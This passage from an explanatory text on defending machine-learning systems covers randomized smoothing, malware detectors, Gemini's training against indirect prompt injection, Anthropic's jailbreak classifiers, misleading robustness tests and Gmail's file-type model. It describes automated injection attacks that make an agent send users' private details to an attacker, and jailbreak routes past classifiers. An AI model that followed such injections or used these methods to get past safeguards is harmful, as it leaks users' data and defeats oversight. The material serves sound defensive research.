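If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and 90% of copies get the same answer, then $R$ is 0.32. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 pixel values, so an attacker who spreads a change of this size evenly can shift each value by only about 0.006, or 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. More noise increases $R$ when the same share of copies agree, but also makes images harder to classify.

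The operator has to estimate $p_A$ from the votes. If all 1,000 copies agree, then by the rule of three from the previous section, $p_A$ is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, so $R$ is at least 0.69. This takes 1,000 runs of the model for one input, and when the vote is close, the operator can't certify any answer. The guarantee is also only that the answer will stay the same, even if it was wrong to begin with. It gives no useful protection against cropping or rotating a photograph, which changes many pixels by a lot.

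### Models that added content cannot fool

Sometimes a developer can rule out a whole class of attacks through the form of the model. Malware authors can easily add harmless content to a file, as in the attack on Cylance, while removing the malicious part would defeat their purpose. Suppose a detector adds up weighted features:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times feature $i$ occurs in the file. Since no weight is negative, adding content can't lower the score $s$.

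For example, suppose a file's malicious code scores 5 and the detector blocks anything above 4. An ordinary model might subtract 0.2 for each string that is common in trusted software, so ten copied strings would lower the score to 3 and let the file through. In the constrained model, the score stays at 5 no matter how many strings the attacker adds. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to neural networks in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*.

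Training such a model requires no attack steps, and running it takes no more computation than running an ordinary one. However, the developer has to choose the features carefully. If one feature is the share of the file made up of suspicious code, an attacker can lower the score by padding the file. The model also can't lower a file's score based on evidence that the file is harmless, which may cause more false alarms. The vendor can reduce these with a separate check for something attackers can't copy, such as a valid digital signature from a known software company. An attacker can still get through by rewriting the malicious code to remove the suspicious features.

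### Training a language model to resist prompt injection

Developers of language models can train the model itself to resist attacks or put separate classifiers around it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini itself to resist attacks.

Shi and colleagues simulated a user who has mentioned a passport number or other private detail in a conversation and then asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry. The retrieved text contains an injection. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a tool that sends the detail to the attacker in the correct format. The attacker doesn't know the conversation, so one injection has to work across many of them. They developed each injection on one set of conversations and measured its success on 500 others.

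Three automated attacks generated the injections. In TAP, a language model proposes several versions and develops those that bring Gemini's response closest to the tool call the attacker wants. Actor-Critic uses one model to write injections and another to suggest improvements, based on how likely Gemini is to comply. Beam Search adds random pieces of text and keeps those that raise this likelihood. In every setting, at least one of the attacks succeeded on more than 70% of test conversations with an undefended Gemini 2.0. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

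To build training data, the team generated varied conversations and thousands of successful injections. For each injection, it produced a safe response in which Gemini carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. It trained Gemini 2.5 further on these examples (fine-tuning) and also used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows the success rates of new attacks that were designed against each model and targeted passport numbers.

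| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points. Some of the protection carried over to the tool missing from the training data, but TAP still succeeded almost every time against it. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable, which Shi and colleagues think made it better at following natural-language injections, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

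Adding an instruction not to reveal private information helped much more against TAP in the calendar test, cutting its success rate to 10.8% with Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% with Gemini 2.5. But users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, such as a passport number with an airline.

Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability, and cite Gemini 2.5's score on the public leaderboard LMArena, which matched those of other top models. That score doesn't measure how often an agent refuses a legitimate instruction in an email, so an operator would have to test this on its own tasks. Once trained, the model costs no more to run.

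### Adding classifiers around a language model

Anthropic built separate classifiers to stop jailbreaks that would reveal how to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution" of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Language models used these rules to generate training examples, then translated and reworded the examples and turned some into jailbreaks. One of the trained classifiers checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

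The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. The team gave them ten forbidden questions to get answered and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have used it.

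An improved version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers lowered the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test with about 10,000 prompts. It increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and used 23.7% more compute. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also describes a public challenge in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. The system held for five days before four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

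In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past the two classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts or disguising the answer. They replaced both with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This took more compute, so they added a lightweight first stage that checks everything and passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on numbers the guarded model has already produced while writing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

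| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight questions. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary of the work, reports that the final system needs about 1% extra computation and that its refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's. That comparison uses the 0.38% refusal rate from 2025. In the newer tests, the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073%, and the final system's is about a third lower than that.

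The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weaker than it looks in the table. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have expected to find 3.7, but if attempts were independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The evidence that the final system needs less computation is much stronger.

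Nobody in that test found a universal jailbreak. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the reward programme broke the earlier two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The definition of "universal" also matters, because a narrow jailbreak can still do serious harm if it gives an attacker the one answer they need. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic maintained in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model, and described the jailbreak that had prompted US government action as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

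### Choosing between the two

Classifiers blocked far more jailbreaks than training the model to refuse did. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their reward programme. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the prototype's input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The prototype refused 44% of traffic, but the improved method did better still on the same kind of content while refusing about 1.74%.

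Classifiers are less well suited to prompt injection, because whether an action is harmful can depend on what the user wanted. Forwarding an email is harmful only if the user didn't want it forwarded, whereas a recipe for a nerve agent is forbidden whoever asks for it. Shi and colleagues tested four ways of detecting injections around Gemini 2.0 and found that they performed only moderately well. One looked for improbable text, and the best attack succeeded against it more than 90% of the time, even when the researchers let it wrongly flag 1% of harmless data.

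Cost and control also affect the choice. A company that rents its language model can still put a classifier in front of it, and update the classifier for a new attack without changing the main model's behavior on other inputs. For prompt injection, the company should combine whatever resistance the model has with limits on what the agent can do.

### How tests mislead

A test that overstates robustness can make robust training look worth its cost when it isn't. The payment company's test indicated that robust training lowered the attack success rate from 60% to 30%. If the true rate after training were 55%, the training would save only $125,000 a year at a cost of $700,000.

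Weak attacks are the most common cause. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, compare the average loss $L$ under the worst permitted changes with the average loss $\hat{L}_f$ that a particular attack $f$ causes. They call the difference obscurity:

$$\text{obscurity} = L - \hat{L}_f \ge 0$$

The loss measured under an attack can't exceed the model's worst-case loss, because no attack does more damage than the worst permitted change. A low measured loss can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is poor at finding the model's mistakes.

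Gradient masking can make a model look more robust than it is. The defence makes the model's gradients tiny, noisy or misleading, so attacks that follow gradients fail even though adversarial inputs still exist. Uesato and colleagues used an attack that needs no gradients. It changes all pixels slightly at random, compares the error with that of the opposite change, and combines many such comparisons to choose a direction. With this method, accuracy under attack fell from 75% to below 10% for PixelDefend, which cleans images before classifying them, and from 75% to zero for another defence that removes noise from images. They found no comparable fall for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, for which accuracy under attack had been 47%.

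The Gemini team's tests nearly ran into the same problem. Injections developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which looked like strong protection. New attacks designed against Gemini 2.5 then reached the 94.6% success rate in the table above. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published language-model defences tested. Testers therefore need to know how the defence works and have time to design attacks against it.

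The test should also use realistic constraints. A red team that is allowed to change the age of an account in a fraud test will find weaknesses that no customer could exploit. If it is only allowed to change each pixel of an image slightly, it will miss attacks that crop the image. For malware, the testers should run every altered file to confirm that it still causes damage.

Finally, the operator should test the whole system in the configuration it will use. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept jailbreak prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. They tried five system prompts, each describing a personality without mentioning safety. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%. In another case, the rate fell from 54% to 2%. In 18 of 21 combinations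 of model and attack, at least one of the five prompts raised the success rate. The models were small and mostly old, so newer ones may vary less. Even so, a supplier's test with no system prompt is weak evidence of how well a customer's chatbot will resist jailbreaks.

Testing the whole system also reveals faults outside the model. During the attack on Anthropic's prototype, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made it appear that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error. By contrast, Shi and colleagues attacked Gemini without the other safeguards in Google's products, so their success rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve in practice.

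### Signs of a false result

Several patterns suggest that a test has overstated a model's robustness:

- An adaptive attack does worse than one copied from an undefended model. This happened in 8 of 24 comparisons in the Gemini study, and Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence misled the attack's search without making the model safe.
- An attack with full access to the model does worse than a black-box attack, or random changes find errors that the gradient attack missed.
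- Accuracy stays high when the attacker may change everything. An attacker who can turn every image the same grey should reduce any classifier to guessing.
- More steps or restarts keep lowering the accuracy, which means the attack had not finished searching.
- The developer used the same attack to train the model, choose the checkpoint and run the final test.
- The model also fails ordinary tasks or refuses many ordinary requests. An agent that can't use its email tool correctly will resist an injection that depends on it, but may become vulnerable once someone fixes the tool.
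- An automated grader decides what counts as a success, and nobody has checked its decisions. In Anthropic's public challenge, the grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions. The most successful participants in the earlier test mainly exploited the way it scored answers, for instance by getting the model to write very long ones.

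## A worked case: Gmail's file-type model

Google had to make this kind of decision about a model that helps protect Gmail users from malware. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers got a malicious file past Gmail's checks, compared six defences and helped Google deploy one. They did most of the work at Google and Google DeepMind, so the paper is a company's account of its own system.

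### How a file-type model became a security control

The model, called Magika, identifies a file's type from its contents, because a sender can give a file any name. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of the file. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues trained it on 24 million files of 113 types, and it scored 99% in their tests (*Magika*, 2024). Its weights take up about a megabyte of memory, and it classifies a file in less than 6 milliseconds on one ordinary processor.

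Gmail first checks an attachment for signs of known malware. Magika and some older tools then determine which specialised scanner examines the file, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. Running every scanner on every file would take too many resources. According to Google's announcement of the model's public release, *Magika* (2024), better file-type identification let the company examine 11% more files with its specialised document scanners.

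Google published the model, Magika, in February 2024, when Gmail was already using it. Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers could use the public model to find small changes to files that would mislead it, and that making it resistant would take significant work. Gmail used it anyway because it was more accurate than the older tools on many important file types. Magika doesn't detect malware itself, but if it misidentifies a malicious file, Gmail could send the file to a scanner that wasn't built to recognise it.

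### The attack and its conditions

Nasr and colleagues sent test files through Gmail and found that its file-type model behaved like Magika, the public model. The two had the same weights, so anyone who downloaded Magika had the knowledge of a white-box attacker.

The researchers used gradients to choose which bytes to change, and altered only those that a program ignores when it opens the file, such as comments in a PDF. On seven common formats, changing 13 bytes misled Magika 90% of the time. With more changes, the attack always succeeded. The altered files kept a valid format. The researchers confirmed that the malware still worked in the files from their demonstration, but they did not confirm this for the others.

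The 90% figure is for Magika alone. The researchers also report getting one malicious PDF through the whole of Gmail, which took more work. They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect and altered it to mislead the older file-type tools as well as Magika. They also had to remove the ".pdf" ending from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner, however Magika classified it. Gmail blocked files ending in ".exe" before they reached Magika.

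With these changes, the PDF arrived at a second account the researchers controlled. It opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux that can recognise a PDF without the .pdf ending. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to add the ending back. The demonstration gives no success rate for attacks on the whole system.

### Comparing the defences

Google could have stopped using Magika, but fewer files would then have reached the right scanner. It could also have run a different, private model in Gmail, but attackers could still have used the public model and its training method to prepare a transfer attack.

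Nasr and colleagues tested such attacks against several private versions of Magika, using the same 1,130 files throughout, ten of each type. They assumed that the attacker could collect similar training data and train substitute models.

| Defence | Effect on clean accuracy | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with a new random seed | Little or none | 35% success with 10 bytes changed and one substitute; more substitutes regained most of the loss |
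| Use a different network design | Little or none | Less success with one substitute, more with several varied ones |
| Read different parts of the file | Little or none | Over 90% success with up to 4,096 substitutes |
| Adversarial training | Fell from 99% to 97% with a 10-byte limit, and below 90% with 15 | Near-total success once the attacker exceeded the limit |
| Make the public model's gradients differ from the private one's | No significant loss | Less success at first, but more substitutes restored it |
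| Scramble the input with a secret key | Small loss | 20% success with 50 bytes changed and 512 substitutes |

Retraining with a new seed gives the private model different weights. At 10 bytes, this reduced the success rate to 35%, compared with 90% for the white-box attack. An attacker can counter this cheaply by training several substitute models and looking for inputs that fool more than one of them, since those inputs are more likely to fool the private model too. Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika in 6 days and 21 hours on one graphics card. If renting a similar card costs 50 cents an hour, each substitute costs about $80.

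Changing which parts of the file the model reads made it harder to transfer attacks from substitute models. But an attacker could send files with shifted contents, use the system's classifications to estimate which parts the model read, and train substitutes to read those parts. This adaptive attack needed fewer substitutes than training them to read randomly chosen parts.

Adversarial training substantially reduced accuracy. For a service that handles 100 billion files a week, a loss of two percentage points means about 2 billion more misidentified files each week. The real number could be quite different, because the test used equal numbers of common and rare types. The test is also weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because Nasr and colleagues generated the adversarial examples against the public model, whereas the usual method generates them against the model being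 trained. They treated the result as a baseline and didn't develop the method further.

The fifth defence, called similarity unpairing, comes from Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. They studied companies that run a large image model on their servers and publish a smaller version for phones. With the small model in hand, an attacker needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the large one. Their defence trains the public model further to keep its answers accurate while making its gradients point in different directions from the private model's:

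$$L_{\text{public}} = L(\theta', x, y) + \lambda \cos\bigl(g_{\theta'}(x),\, g_{\theta}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta'$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the public and private models, and $g$ is the gradient of a model's error with respect to its input. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the difference between the gradients matters compared with accuracy. For Magika, an attacker who trained more substitutes with the same objective could overcome much of the protection. The method also can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

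### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence that Google deployed scrambles the bytes before the model reads them. It uses one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used method of encryption. If $P_K$ is the scrambling with secret key $K$, and $g_\theta$ is now the private classifier, the whole system computes

$$f(x) = g_\theta(P_K(x)) .$$

The software divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16. In each block, a standard AES round replaces every byte according to a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with the key. Google trains the private model on files scrambled in the same way. Since the key doesn't change between files, blocks that are identical in files of the same format are still identical after scrambling, and the model can learn to recognise them.

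Full AES encryption uses at least ten rounds, but that would destroy most of the patterns the model needs. After one standard round, a change to one byte affects four bytes of its block. After two rounds, it affects all 16. Nasr and colleagues found that one round had little effect on accuracy, while more rounds reduced it significantly. Accuracy also fell when they linked the blocks so that each depended on the one before, probably because identical blocks no longer looked alike. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

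The scrambling hinders transfer attacks because a change that misleads a model trained with one key has a different effect under another key. An attacker can train substitutes with many keys and look for a change that misleads them all, but AES has at least $2^{128}$ possible keys. Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitutes with different keys. Training that many for the original training time would cost about $42,000 at 50 cents an hour. Magika was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the training data, so an attacker who stopped after three passes might pay only about $4,200.

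Even with those 512 substitutes, the attack had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. That isn't a serious obstacle for malware authors, because in most common binary formats they can change more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes without affecting how the file works. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes doesn't fully measure an attacker's effort, and that changing many bytes at random can also mislead the defended model. The result is good evidence that the public model is now much less useful to an attacker, but weaker evidence that Magika is hard to fool.

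### Who could still get through

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) had already proposed using a secret key to defend image classifiers in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*. They followed the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. They warned that an attacker who could see the scrambled input could easily find the key, or train a replacement for the scrambling step and compute gradients through it.

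Google may have to protect the private model's weights as well as its key. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke an earlier defence that shuffled an image's pixels with a secret key. They assumed that the attacker had the classifier's trained weights but not the key. They trained a small network to replace the shuffling so that the unchanged classifier still gave correct answers. They could then attack the two networks together with ordinary gradient methods and use the resulting images against the real system.

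This makes the defence a poor fit for antivirus software on customers' computers, where an attacker can take the software apart and find both. It suits a server better, but an employee or an intruder could still copy them. If the key leaks, Google would have to train a new model with a new key, because the old model was trained on files scrambled with the leaked one. Training the original Magika took about a week.

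An attacker with unlimited queries can find adversarial inputs to the private model by trial and error, without the key. Nasr and colleagues report that attacking the deployed model directly would succeed more often than a transfer attack. In Gmail, the sender sees only whether the attachment arrives, which slows the search. Limits on accounts and messages would slow it further.

### What other operators can learn from it

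Publishing a deployed model's weights gives attackers white-box knowledge, so an operator may prefer to publish one model and use another. Nasr and colleagues' results show that retraining the same design with a new seed isn't enough. A private model with different training data and a different design would be safer, but Hong and colleagues point out that the company would then have to maintain two separate training systems. One benefit of publication is that outside researchers can look for weaknesses.

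The case also shows why an operator should trace which systems use each model's answers. A security review that covered only malware detectors would have missed Magika. Magika's developers had warned in writing about attacks, but it was Gmail's decision to rely on it for routing. For any helper model, an operator can ask which protection fails if the model's answer is wrong.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool, though not impossible, that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system. An attacker would then have to defeat a specialised scanner or find another route. This is a sensible aim when a defence takes few resources, and at Gmail's scale the resources used for training are negligible per file.

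The six defences all changed the models or their input. Gmail could also send a file to several scanners when it has no recognisable ending, or when Magika and the older tools disagree. Either measure would increase scanning costs, but neither would depend on a secret key. It isn't possible to say whether scrambling was the best choice for Gmail without figures for those costs and for how much malware each measure would stop.

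Other operators can't assume that scrambling would work as well for them. Nasr and colleagues think it worked because file types differ so much that their patterns survive scrambling. Harder tasks may lose more accuracy. When MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) tested another secret-key defence on ImageNet photographs in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, clean accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%. The people who tested Gmail's defence also designed it, so an adaptive attack by an independent team would be a stronger test. The Gmail study doesn't report any criminal use of the attack.

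Gmail's private defence doesn't protect other organisations that use the public model. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month. Many of those users may only want to sort files, but a company that relies on the public model to choose a malware scanner for each file faces the same threat as Gmail did. Nasr and colleagues have published the code for their defence but not the training data, so a company that wanted to use it would have to collect its own files and train a private model with its own key.

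## Monitoring a deployed model for attacks

An operator that relies on spotting attacks in progress must record the inputs its model receives and have software or staff check the record for signs of an attack. With both, Google could notice someone searching by trial and error for a file that misleads Gmail's private model.

### What to record

An investigator has to work out what the attacker sent, how the model answered and what happened next. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, lists fields that help with this. The table combines some of these fields with the action taken and the later outcome, which matter especially for classifiers.

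| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Time, account and session | To put events in order and find others by the same person |
| Input, or a protected digest of it | To see what the attacker sent and who else sent it |
| Version of the model, its settings and its system prompt | To know which system made the decision |
| Output and score | To see what the attacker learned |
| Documents read and tools called, for an AI agent | To trace an injected instruction from its source to its effect |
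| Action taken, such as blocking a payment | To separate the model's decision from a rule's or a person's |
| Later outcome, such as a disputed charge | To find out whether the decision was right |

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so CoSAI advises operators to keep the original output. It also recommends tracking which user inputs enter the training data, so investigators can tell which later models an attacker may have influenced.

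Storage is rarely an obstacle for a fraud model. The payment company from the earlier examples would need 20 GB to store a year's 10 million payments at 2,000 bytes each. Privacy is a harder problem. In a post on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft says that many AI systems log very little, delete records early and anonymise inputs, which leaves investigators with less evidence. It advises companies to resolve the conflict between privacy and keeping evidence before an incident.

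One compromise is to keep a protected digest, a short string that software computes from the input and a secret key. Identical inputs give identical digests, so the operator can count repeats without keeping the content. An outsider who stole the digests but not the key couldn't use them to test guesses about what customers had bought. However, a tiny change to the input produces a different digest, and a reviewer can't recover the input from its digest. The company might therefore keep full inputs for a few months, suspicious ones for longer, and digests for a year. If customers have 120 days to dispute a payment, deleting inputs after 90 days would make some disputes impossible to investigate.

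### Repeated near-copies

A black-box attacker usually sends many slightly different versions of one input to see how the answer changes. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed a detector that looks for these near-copies. It is stateful because it stores earlier queries.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to compare new images with earlier ones that is fast enough for millions of images. The software rounds the pixel values coarsely, slides a short window along them and hashes the contents of each window. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint, and flags a new image if more than 25 match those of an earlier one. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,053 windows of 20 values each, so changing one value affects at most 20 windows and, on average, less than one of the 50 hashes. The fingerprints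 for a million images take up about 2 GB.

Blacklight detected every attack in tests on four image tasks, usually within two to seven queries, although detecting one slower method took up to 48 on average. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. False alarms stayed below 0.1%. Clearing the fingerprints every day would save space, and an attacker who waited for each reset would still need about three years with the fastest attack.

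The tests also showed that detecting an attack doesn't necessarily stop it. Chen and colleagues' detector detected every attack on CIFAR-10 but flagged less than 2% of the queries, because it cleared its memory after each detection. Its designers assumed the operator would then ban the account, but attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

Any such detector has to balance missed attacks against false alarms, as Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain. Let $H(x)$ be the features that the detector extracts from an input, and $\tau$ the distance below which it treats two inputs as near-copies. Then

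$$\text{detection rate} = P\bigl(\|H(x+\delta)-H(x)\| \le \tau\bigr)$$

$$\text{false alarm rate} = P\bigl(\|H(x_1)-H(x_2)\| \le \tau\bigr)$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unrelated honest inputs. A larger $\tau$ raises both rates. When Li and colleagues lowered Blacklight's threshold from 25 matching digests to 15, detection of one attack that made large changes rose from 40% to 95%, but false alarms rose from almost none to 0.74%.

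Those false alarm rates come from collections of mostly dissimilar pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that legitimate inputs can also resemble each other, such as successive frames from a security camera. Performance also varies with the kind of input. For malware, *MalProtect* (2023) reports that attackers evaded earlier stateful detectors more than 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded its own design at most about 18% of the time.

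Newer detectors need even fewer queries to detect an attack, with *AdvQDet* (2024) needing an average of 2.66. But adaptive attackers have defeated stateful detectors, so an operator should treat them as one signal among several. Like rate limits, these detectors also provide little protection against transfer attacks.

### Unusual inputs and scores

An attacker looking for the smallest change that fools a model will send many inputs near the decision boundary, where two answers are almost equally likely. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier method that flags accounts that send many such inputs. The warning may come late, because an attacker who has reached the boundary has almost succeeded.

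A model's score is a poor guide to whether an input is unusual, since a malware detector, for example, can be confident about a program unlike anything in its training data. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues studied a better measure for malware detectors in *Transcending Transcend* (2020). Their system, Transcendent, improves on the earlier Transcend. Both withhold predictions that no longer fit the training data because of drift, a change over time in the inputs or in what they mean.

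Suppose the detector labels a new app harmless. Transcendent calculates a number $a(x)$ for how poorly the app fits that label, and compares it with the same number $a_i$ for each of $n$ known harmless apps:

$$t(x) = \frac{\text{number of known apps with } a_i \ge a(x)}{n}$$

If only 12 of 1,000 known harmless apps fit as poorly as the new one, $t$ is 0.012. With a threshold of 0.05, the system would reject the prediction and send the app to an analyst.

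Barbero and colleagues trained a detector on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. They measured F1, which combines the share of malware the detector catches with the share of its malware verdicts that are correct. Without rejection, the detector became worse than random guessing in less than a year. Two of the three versions of Transcendent kept F1 above 0.8 for two years on the predictions they accepted. One version averaged an F1 of 0.83 over the whole test period, compared with 0.53 when predictions were rejected based on the detector's own probabilities.

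In those two versions, all the malware among the rejected apps would have got past the detector. However, F1 doesn't count harmless apps that the detector correctly passes, so it can't show how many of them the system held back needlessly. The workload also depends on volume. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, and Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. But the test collection contained only about 140 apps per day. At ten times that volume, the same rejection rate would produce about 260 rejected apps a day.

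### Patterns across accounts

An attacker who spreads queries across many accounts may look harmless in each one. The operator can group accounts that share a device, payment card or delivery address, or compare each query with those from all accounts, as Blacklight does.

Hooda and colleagues cite a model-theft detector that forced attackers to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. At the account prices used earlier, 65 accounts would cost $325, or $6,500 if each needed a false identity. Grouping accounts that share an internet address or card produces false alarms, because students in one building may share an address and families share cards.

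### Outcomes that contradict predictions

Later events can show that the model was wrong even when the input looked normal. If a cardholder reverses an approved payment through the bank (a chargeback), the company can compare that payment with others the model recently approved. For a chatbot, Microsoft suggests watching for spikes in user reports. It warns that companies without such signals may first hear about an incident on social media.

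This evidence arrives slowly. The payment company suffers about 58 successful attacks a week, so if chargebacks take six weeks, a new trick could cost it about $173,000 before the first chargeback appears. Some chargebacks come from honest customers who don't recognise a shop's name. The company also only finds out whether a blocked payment was honest if the customer complains.

Appeals partly fill that gap. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number of appeals. These figures don't show what share of bans were wrong, because some wrongly banned users probably never appealed and reviewers may have rejected valid appeals.

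### Telling an attack from drift

When errors or alerts increase, the operator has to find out whether someone is attacking the model or ordinary behaviour has changed. A wrong diagnosis could lead the operator to block customers who have only started shopping differently, or to treat an attacker's inputs as normal.

Comparing segments is a good way to start. If the payment company's risk scores rise in December for almost every group of customers, seasonal shopping is the likely reason. If they rise only for week-old accounts buying gift cards, an attack is more likely. When Barbero and colleagues compared malware with harmless apps, the share of malware that Transcendent rejected tracked the unprotected detector's decline, while the share of harmless apps it rejected stayed fairly stable. This suggests that changes in malware caused most of the decline.

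The company can also look at scores just below the threshold. Suppose it blocks payments that score above 0.80, and 2% of approved payments normally score between 0.75 and 0.80. If that share reaches 9% among new accounts, someone may be adjusting payments until they pass. The order of the inputs can provide further evidence. Lee and colleagues note that an attacker chooses each query based on the model's previous answers, while the next frame from a camera doesn't depend on those answers.

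The investigator should also check whether anyone is profiting from the change. Four hundred unusual payments to 300 unrelated shops probably reflect a new habit among customers, but 400 payments to three recently opened shops deserve a closer look.

These comparisons can mislead. Ordinary drift can also affect a single segment, as when a shopping app becomes popular with students, and honest people may keep payments just below a limit they know about. An attack that produces confident wrong answers won't appear near the threshold. In malware detection, drift and attacks partly overlap, since criminals cause much of the drift by rewriting their programs to avoid detection.

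### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. If $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f} .$$

The payment company's 10 million payments include 5,000 attacks, or 0.05%. A detector that catches 90% of them raises 4,500 real alerts. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 99,950 ordinary payments, so only 4.3% of the roughly 104,000 alerts are real. The table shows how this changes with the false alarm rate, assuming that each review takes five minutes and staff cost $40 an hour.

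| False alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,500 | 99,950 | 4.3% | $348,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,500 | 9,995 | 31% | $48,000 |
| 0.01% | 4,500 | about 1,000 | 82% | $18,000 |

Catching more attacks hardly helps with this problem. Even if the detector found all 5,000 attacks, only 4.8% of alerts would be real at a false alarm rate of 1%. Reviewers who see 20 false alarms for each attack may also start to dismiss alerts without reading them properly.

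An attack that takes many queries is easier to detect as a whole than one query at a time. If a detector flagged only 1% of an attacker's queries, independently of each other, it would still almost certainly flag at least one query in an attack that used 1,000. The company can then require several flags on related accounts before it alerts anyone, which removes many isolated false alarms. Looking at queries together doesn't help against an attack that succeeds on the first try.

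### Cheap filters before costly review

An operator can reduce false alarms by running a filter that needs little computation on every input, then a more computationally intensive check on the inputs it flags. People then review only the inputs that the second check also flags.

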